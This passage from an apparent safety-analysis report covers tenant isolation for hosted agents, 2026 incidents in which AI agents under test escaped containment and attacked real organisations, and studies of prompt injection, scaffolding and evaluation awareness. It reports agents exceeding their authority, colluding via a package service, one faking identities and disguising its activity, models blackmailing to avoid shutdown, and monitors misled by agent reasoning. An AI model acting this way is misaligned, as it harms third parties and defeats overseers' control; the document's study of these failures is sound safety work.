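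Cells protect tenants from one another but not from the host. A host administrator can read a tenant's access tokens and files, and OpenClaw says that protection against a compromised host is not a goal. The safety argument therefore still assumes a trusted operator, but that operator is now the hosting company. The office could support this assumption with evidence about how the company controls its administrators' access, but not by testing the agent.

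Isolation also doesn't stop an agent from harming its own tenant. A cell can still send data to the internet unless the host restricts it, so an attacker could use a malicious email to make the office's agent send out the office's files. NVIDIA likewise says that an agent in a virtual machine still needs limits on its tools. It also rules out sharing a workspace among several users or using one to serve an application to other people.

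According to AWS, one agent shared by many customers is cheaper to run and easier to manage and update. Some agents hardly need to distinguish between customers, because they treat everyone alike and keep no sensitive data. An agent that answers questions about train times might be one. AWS also says a shared agent can learn from the experience of all its customers. But if that experience includes private work, the agent could reveal one customer's business to another.

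For an agent that handles private data, AWS proposes passing the tenant's identity with each request, in a signed token that each component can check. AWS considers this fairly easy for a single agent and harder when several agents work together, perhaps from different companies. Each agent has to work out which tenant it is serving, and all of them have to agree on how to pass that information on. The system then depends on the same kind of check that Dify lacked.

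### Dividing the work between platform and customer

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes who is responsible for what instead of prescribing one form of isolation. If a company runs its own agent, it manages the machine, the credentials and the access controls. If a provider runs the platform, the provider often becomes responsible for keeping tenants apart. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can open, what authority it has and which actions need approval. If the platform stores credentials, the provider has to protect them, and the customer has to limit what those credentials allow.

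The guidance also says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This is reasonable for decisions the customer makes. An office that gives a hosted agent its payroll password can't blame the platform if an employee then uses the agent to look up everyone's salary. The rule is less convincing for tenant isolation, which the customer can't build or inspect. OpenAI is itself a provider, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided. The ChatGPT flaw became public the month after the guidance, and only OpenAI could fix it.

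OpenAI acknowledges that parts of a platform may be opaque to customers and advises them to find out what evidence the provider can offer. A customer's safety argument will therefore contain at least one premise that the provider has to support. Hospital staff in Yakima were in a similar position when they asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could have caused an overdose.

Customers can still limit the damage if that premise is false. OpenAI recommends estimating an agent's "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible with all enforced controls in place. If the design office kept its payroll off the platform, a failure of tenant isolation might expose some drawings to other tenants, but not the staff's salaries.

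### Who is responsible when someone crosses a stated limit?

On a platform such as Asana's, keeping customers apart is part of what the vendor sells, so a failure to do so is a fault in the product. OpenClaw never promised to protect hostile users of the same gateway from each other. Its documentation lists the kinds of reports that the project commonly closes without action. These include reports that assume hostile users share a machine or configuration, reports that mistake a session key for a form of authorization, and reports of prompt injection that doesn't get past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox.

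The project tries to filter out such reports early. It asks people who want a quick response to state that their report doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway, according to a copy of its security policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*.

There is a good case for this policy. Deployers learn from a stated limit what they have to provide themselves, much as a car maker learns from a part's assumptions of use what the part needs from the vehicle. The project can't see who uses each installation or whether those users trust one another. Everyone on a gateway shares the authority of its tools by design, so protecting users from each other would require a different product. The project's alternative is to run a separate gateway for each group.

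Despite its list of closed findings, OpenClaw still accepts reports about boundaries it has promised to maintain. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records a flaw in the guard meant to stop an agent from making lasting changes to the gateway's settings. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable feature, but the project still rated the flaw high severity because its security model treats the AI model as untrusted.

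Critics reply that people will predictably exceed a limit that nothing enforces. A gateway still works normally when its users distrust each other, and it shows no error to warn the operator that the safety argument no longer applies. The limits of Windows NT's security rating were also public, but buyers still cited the rating for networked machines.

A developer who blogs as liyouqi describes crossing OpenClaw's limit in good faith. The developer tried to keep several users apart on one gateway by labeling each tenant, then read the project's policy and concluded that this was "not an OpenClaw bug". The developer then planned to run several isolated containers on one machine for groups of 5 to 20 people. The developer followed the written limit after reading it, but had already tried to build the wrong system. Other developers may never read it, and their users are even less likely to.

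Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against such risks, makes a broader criticism in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. It argues that OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted material, such as web pages, and its powerful tools. Giving each tenant a separate gateway would not address this criticism, which concerns text from strangers rather than rival tenants. The guard on the gateway's settings is an enforced boundary, but it restricts only changes to those settings, not an agent's other uses of its tools.

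OpenClaw's software can't detect whether users distrust one another, but its security audit can look for signs that they do. The audit normally lists agents' ability to read one another's sessions as informational, and raises it to a warning if it finds such signs. The project could also make an operator confirm that all users belong to one trusted team before the gateway accepts a second person. Some operators would confirm without thinking, but even a false answer would be a decision that an investigator could find later.

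Commercial vendors also point to their customers' choices. Atlassian tells customers that connecting MCP clients to its products is "a customer-elected action", and suggests precautions. After the Capital One breach, Amazon made a similar point about its customers' settings. A customer who connects an agent accepts some risk but does not choose how the vendor separates one tenant from another.

It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it can check and change. By that standard, OpenClaw can reasonably close a report about hostile users sharing one gateway. Closing the report means that the project doesn't protect against such users, not that the gateway is safe, so whoever runs the gateway has to provide that protection.

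By the same standard, a company that installs OpenClaw once and rents access to many customers has become the platform and is responsible for keeping those customers separate. It can't defend itself by citing OpenClaw's documentation, because it didn't follow the instruction there to run a separate gateway for each customer.

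## From a sealed test environment to live systems

A developer who tests an agent where it can reach nothing real, as the design office's owner did with her practice mailbox, can set aside most questions about users, networks and operators. AI companies use the same reasoning for much more dangerous tests, in which they tell an agent to break into computers. In 2026, several of these agents reached the live systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

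### Why testers let an agent attack

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The testers build a small network for an invented company and hide a piece of information in it, called the flag, which the agent has to break in to find. The developer wants to know the most a new model could do before deciding which safeguards to release it with, so it switches off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

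In the design office's risk formula, harm required a harmful instruction, an agent that followed it, and the authority to do damage. A capture-the-flag exercise brings the first two factors close to 1, because the testers give the instruction and want the agent to follow it. The risk then depends almost entirely on whether the agent can reach any real systems. Clymer and colleagues would call the safety argument here a control argument, and its only control is isolation.

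A safety argument that relies only on the test environment being isolated doesn't require knowing how the model behaves, which testers are usually still finding out. But if the environment isn't isolated, an agent with orders to attack and no filters is connected to other people's computers, and the argument gives no other reason to consider the test safe.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic assessed all four in September and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

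All four incidents happened in environments built by the same outside company, Irregular, which tests models for AI developers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Neither company noticed until July, although the earliest incident dated from January.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model made of the target | Consequence |
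|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan led through PyPI, a public registry of software | Called the internet a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real but took it to be part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user records |
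| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Treated the machines it found as part of the exercise | Gained control of an outside system and read one person's personal information |

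The harm could have been worse, but PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so the lack of complaints was not evidence that the environment was sealed.

In these four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide evidence, coordinated with other agents, or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

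### How the models read the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated, partly because the systems around it showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic later showed each result from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, which had spent some time testing whether its internet was real, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

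Researchers also reran the models from chosen points with altered evidence. When they added signs that Mythos 5's target was real, just before it settled on its plan, it said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside the test was unchanged at about 45%. Adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

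Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns and about 67% of those that included proof that the company was a long-established business. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Unlike Mythos 5, which wrongly treated a real system as simulated, Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it was allowed to attack, so telling it that the internet was real would probably have achieved little.

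Language models classified most of the results in these experiments, and each rerun began partway through a transcript, after the model had been attacking for some time. Comparisons between altered and unaltered reruns are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### One vendor behind several disclosures

OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case. Irregular had told an OpenAI model that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Meta's incident also involved Irregular. CNN had covered that incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies'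 systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its customers' later disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue that one customer reported on 30 July. The number of companies involved therefore overstates the number of independent mistakes. The developers shared an environment and its faults, though each may have thought of its testing as separate. Ariane 5's backup unit similarly shared an error with the active one.

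Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of steps. Incidents this rare can still be likely across many runs and easy to miss in a sample. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, but a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs had ended.

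### When the agents break the isolation themselves

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, in which models in OpenAI's internal security tests got around the controls that isolated them. Nobody at OpenAI had left the internet open by mistake. The test environment let agents install software through a package service, which had internet access for that purpose. The agents made the service a "confused deputy" by getting it to send other requests for them.

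OpenAI had also assumed agents working on separate tasks were isolated from one another, but the agents turned the package service into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up work. In July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

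OpenAI had earlier signs that the isolation was failing. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the package service broke down in early July, the security team repaired and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the repair did not know about the message board or understand what it meant for containment.

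If an agent is good at finding security flaws, the claim that it can't get out of a sealed environment depends partly on its abilities, not just on facts about the setting, such as whether a cable is connected. An isolation argument then contains an inability argument, so it weakens as models improve even if nobody changes the environment.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not isolate its agents from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gave them access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and that it also disabled the developers' filters. AISI separated the agents only from its own internal systems, and that separation held.

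AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its own four incidents, not to everything Mythos 5 did that summer.

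AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only to prepare for the exercise. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The instructions listed the networks in the exercise but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. However, agents went out of bounds in some correctly configured runs as well.

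AISI's account shows that this arrangement was normal practice rather than a lapse by one employee. Willison, a software developer, called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. He has a point about the risk of some attack, but the fake identities would have been harder to predict, since AISI said it had never observed them before.

### A company and a country on the receiving end

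The same kind of failure can start with one person's experiment. In late October, an outsider retrieved large numbers of records from a tool used by sales and support staff at WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* attributes this to a security researcher's agent, which had escaped its isolated environment during a benchmark test. The records contained customers' contact details, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales and support conversations.

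The researcher contacted WorkOS after it published its first notice. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, so the attribution is fairly well supported. The claim that all the data has been deleted depends more on the researcher's own account.

WorkOS had also wrongly assumed that the tool could not be reached from the internet and that a weak credential meant for developers' machines would not work on the live version. The data was exposed only because the test was leaky and the tool was poorly protected. The agent first got in on 25 October, and WorkOS did not notice until 30 October, after the bulk retrieval had finished.

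On 15 October, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that several AI providers had voluntarily reported cases in which their models reached Indian organisations' live systems during research and evaluation runs on the open internet. The affected organisations had not noticed. According to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and The Hindu, the agents exceeded their assigned tasks and read personal data and confidential business records.

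The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that every case was discovered only because the provider disclosed it, while The Hindu also credited CERT-In's own search. CERT-In named neither the providers nor the organisations, so some of these cases may overlap with incidents already described. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) adds that the same warning covered agents run by criminals, a threat unrelated to failed isolation.

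### Two failures in one incident

In Anthropic's incidents, the environment did not match its description in the safety argument, and the models then acted recklessly on what they believed about it. In July, Anthropic initially judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test equipment and how people ran it.

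In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements about them. It now identifies two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic still names the configuration error as the immediate cause.

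The reruns also weakened Anthropic's reassuring July finding that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

Irregular writes that the incident reveals nothing "particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model", because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could easily break into it. This is a good argument about the models' ability, but it doesn't address why they kept going when they had reason to doubt that the site was part of the exercise. Irregular was also mainly discussing the case of the shared name, and the evidence against Mythos 5 comes from a different case.

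In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar describes OpenAI's incident as more about containment than about an attacker, and finds the same lessons in Anthropic's. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security products, and the post predates Anthropic's September assessment. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts. That is hard to believe as a general explanation, because some of the evidence comes from outside the AI companies. GitHub, for example, helped AISI remove what AISI's agents had left behind.

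### What the safety argument should have covered

A fuller argument would have treated harm as the result of several failures in a row:

P(harm) = P(isolation fails) × P(the agent attacks something real, if it fails) × P(nobody stops it in time)

Before the incidents, the argument for these tests concerned only the first factor. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured environment, when it needed several.

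Isolation still deserves the most attention, because testers can check it before a run begins. In this case, they could have found the open connection by trying to use it. Improving the model has a smaller and less certain effect. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. If those figures applied to real tests, the newer model would take such actions about 40% as often, whereas a properly closed network could have prevented all four incidents. The real rates may be lower, because the simulations were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Models may also act differently when they think they are being tested.

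The argument should still have covered how the model would behave once isolation failed. Anthropic had never tested the model on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits. The factors also aren't independent. OpenAI's incident shows that an agent willing to go beyond its task can cause the isolation failure that the first factor measures.

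The third factor has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When it couldn't see that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its environment can therefore make the same mistake about that environment as the agent.

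### Does "it was a simulation" excuse the model?

The people who wrote the prompts are clearly partly responsible, because they told the models something false and instructed them to attack. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove there had been a mistake. Some of the evidence was also mixed. For example, the internal research model received some replies that seemed too fast for the real internet. In July Anthropic called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable.

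The excuse that a model thought it was in a simulation fits only some of the cases. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, though it did treat its targets as part of the exercise. The excuse for those two models could be only that they thought they had permission, and neither seriously checked. Each time Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to attack a real company's live system, it conceded that nobody had.

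Another reason the excuse is weak for Mythos 5 is that it never systematically tested whether its internet was real. Someone who is told that a gun is a stage prop, and then finds what looks like live ammunition, should stop and check before firing. Stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. Its training may have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic warns that this may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

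A safety argument can leave open how much blame a model deserves, but it must allow for false statements in the prompt, because testers make mistakes. An argument that works only if the agent understands its environment accurately fails when the agent is wrong about where it is operating, which is when people most need it to be careful.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, and have the model look for ways out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for solutions elsewhere. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks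 that agents at OpenAI discussed on the message board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

To address the carried-over assumption, Anthropic now wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a misconfiguration makes the claim false, an agent may conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the exercise. The instruction still applies however the network is set up.

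Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, and reports that the monitor reliably catches behaviour like that in the incidents. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and one without them. Anthropic released the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable, but now considers leaving them out a mistake.

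OpenAI is separating its test environments more strictly, so that breaking into one service doesn't open a path to the internet. It also requires monitoring the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests in which they use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company Irregular plans to recheck its environments before each run, partly because someone can at any time register a real domain that matches a fictional company.

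AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access in these exercises instead of allowing it by default. Irregular argues that some tests need access because real attackers use the internet, and a sealed test could underestimate what a model can do. Testers who keep the connection open can't rely on isolation, so they have to show that they can limit what the agent reaches and stop it in time.

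These rules bind the companies that adopted them and the partners who agreed to them. A researcher who runs a security benchmark independently, as in the WorkOS case, may never have agreed to any of them.

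## Whether a model's tested behaviour carries over to a new setting

Most of the failures so far came from the systems around the model, such as an exposed gateway, a shared password or a badly configured test network. A model that reliably behaved well would have made many of them less harmful. The owner of the design office's assistant might count on such behaviour, because she has watched the assistant turn down dubious requests for months and expects it to do the same on the team's server. This is a trustworthiness argument, and it works only if behaviour in one setting is good evidence about behaviour in another.

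### Safety training that covered only chat

Using Anthropic's Claude 4 models as agents introduced a distribution shift between their training and their use. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the behaviour: the safety training encouraged it by accident, other training caused it, or the safety training had gaps. The paper concludes that gaps were largely responsible. The vast majority of the safety training was conversations without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. Better safety data improved the models' behaviour, and later training did not undo the improvement, which counts against the other two explanations.

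Small changes to a scenario also affected the model's behaviour. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

### The same model with and without tools

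Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests each, once in plain chat and once with tools such as a wire transfer or a patient record search. They then looked only at the requests a model had refused in chat:

divergence = refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused 289 requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made unsafe calls for 150 of them (about 52%).

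| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The second version of each request also named the tools to use, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of a more direct request. Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

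A change in the models' internal activity may be part of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with refusing, and in four of the five models it was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model. But this mostly stopped the models from using tools at all, so it did not make them better at choosing safe actions.

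A model can refuse a request in its answer and still attempt the forbidden action in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six leading models 17,420 times with simulated tools in fields such as finance and law. They counted cases in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final answer. With a system prompt that told the model to check whether each action was authorized, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases, which a reviewer who read only the answers would have counted as safe.

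Some of these models may have been exploring before they decided to refuse, but with real tools the action would already have happened. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same pattern in seven models, where 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

Cartagena and Teixeira also varied only the system prompt, which an operator may well rewrite when moving an agent to a new setting. Across prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. With a neutral prompt, Claude's rate was 80% and the other models' rates were between 21% and 33%. Most of that lead came from avoiding tools, since Claude made no calls in 74% of runs. An agent whose work requires tools can't score well that way, and among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the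 time.

### The same model in different scaffolding

A new setting can also use different scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in the files, emails and web pages an agent would read during ordinary office work. Across 120 cases using the OpenClaw scaffolding, the attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safest of five models, and 75% against GPT-5.1, the most vulnerable.

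The success rates with Sonnet 4.6 on two other scaffolds were 45.8% and 48.6%. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the combination of model and scaffold, but this comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. The percentages for the other scaffolds are consistent with 72 cases each, rather than 120. With samples of that size, a gap as large as that between 40.0% and 48.6% would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the scaffold made no difference.

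Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *AutoRedClaw*, which tested several scaffolds with the same set of attacks. The table covers 150 cases in which outside material tried to make lasting changes to an agent's memory, skills or instructions.

| Scaffold | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
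|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| NemoClaw | 60.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Nanobot | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The same Claude model was about ten times as vulnerable on the OpenClaw scaffold as on SeClaw, although SeClaw also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. ZeroClaw protected Claude well with almost no loss of usefulness, but it protected DeepSeek much less. A scaffold's good result with one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

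The researchers kept only attacks that had worked in a trial with DeepSeek on OpenClaw, which inflates the attack success rates for that model and scaffold. This selection can't easily explain the whole pattern, since Nanobot wasn't used in the trial and still did far worse than ZeroClaw when both ran Claude.

Scaffolding sometimes has a smaller effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models answering questions directly and through three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations. The questions measured bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

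An operator who relied on the average across models would have misjudged how the third scaffold affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. With that scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

Some of the effect came from how it was measured. The third scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, so the copies were answering an open-ended question. Gringras found that changing only the question format and the scoring method it requires could move a score by about 5 to 20 points. The tests also measured only answers, and the scaffolds had no dangerous tools to offer. They suggest that scaffolding may change what a model says less than it changes what an agent can be led to do.

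Small comparisons of scaffolds need repeated runs. In an experiment on ability rather than safety, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 2 tasks.

### The same defence in a less predictable environment

Developers also add defences against prompt injection and test them on standard benchmarks. In the widely used AgentDojo benchmark, only 6 of 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require such a change. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. Combining these tasks with planted attacks produced 560 test cases for ten defences.

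Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and 9.0% on the new benchmark. Most of the other strong defences failed differently. CaMeL, for example, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside material. On AgentDojo, it stopped nearly all attacks and the agent remained useful. On the new benchmark, it stopped every attack, but the agents completed none of the tasks, because the necessary steps only became clear during the work.

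An office whose assistant had stopped working would probably turn CaMeL off, and the safety argument would then lose a safeguard that had passed every test. Judged by its security score alone, CaMeL would still seem to have carried over perfectly.

The two benchmarks differ in their attacks, their tools and how predictable their tasks are, so the results can't show which difference mattered most. The agents were also told not to ask the user for confirmation, and a real user might have stopped some of the attacks if asked.

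A fixed benchmark also becomes less informative as models change. Later in 2026, Li, Hu and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, while their own new attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against the same models on OpenClaw. Li, Wen and colleagues had already warned that developers had probably trained newer models on the best-known attack wording. A low attack success rate may therefore mainly show that a model has seen the test's attacks before.

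### When good behaviour does carry over

Training can produce behaviour that extends well beyond the training examples. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce this rate.

Researchers first trained an AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The AI used no tools and faced no temptation itself in these conversations, but they worked as well as the best test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth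 as much training text.

The two approaches differed more on a broader audit for other kinds of misbehaviour, where training on ethical advice improved the results and training on cases like the test did not. For a safety argument, the test-like training is arguably worse than none, because the test no longer reveals the problem even though most of it remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

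In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results for refusals are more mixed. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports that teaching models to refuse in text sometimes reduced harmful tool calls, but the training also made two models stop using tools for harmless requests.

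However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on how models function internally, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best after many attempts, and their first attempt is a good example of what Lindsey describes. Their audits also covered a limited set of problems. Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it still attributed the 2026 test incidents partly to its models' biased reasoning and their willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

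It is also hard to tell from a model's behaviour which kind of training it has had. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models showed different values in new situations. A deployer who sees only good behaviour in familiar cases therefore can't be sure what produced it. The deployer can learn more from the developer's account of the training, and especially from the developer's results on tests unlike the training.

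### When a model takes its situation for a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that its situation is a test. It matters for safety if the model then behaves differently. The rate of misbehaviour in a set of tests is an average of two rates:

measured rate = *s* × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, the true rate in use will be 9.1%, nearly five times as high. More tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the higher rate in use.

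In the extreme case, a model always recognises tests and always behaves well in them. It would then be equally likely to pass whether or not it was safe in deployment, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, passing would provide no evidence of safety. Every argument from tests to deployment must therefore also assume that the model would have behaved the same way if it had taken the situation to be real.

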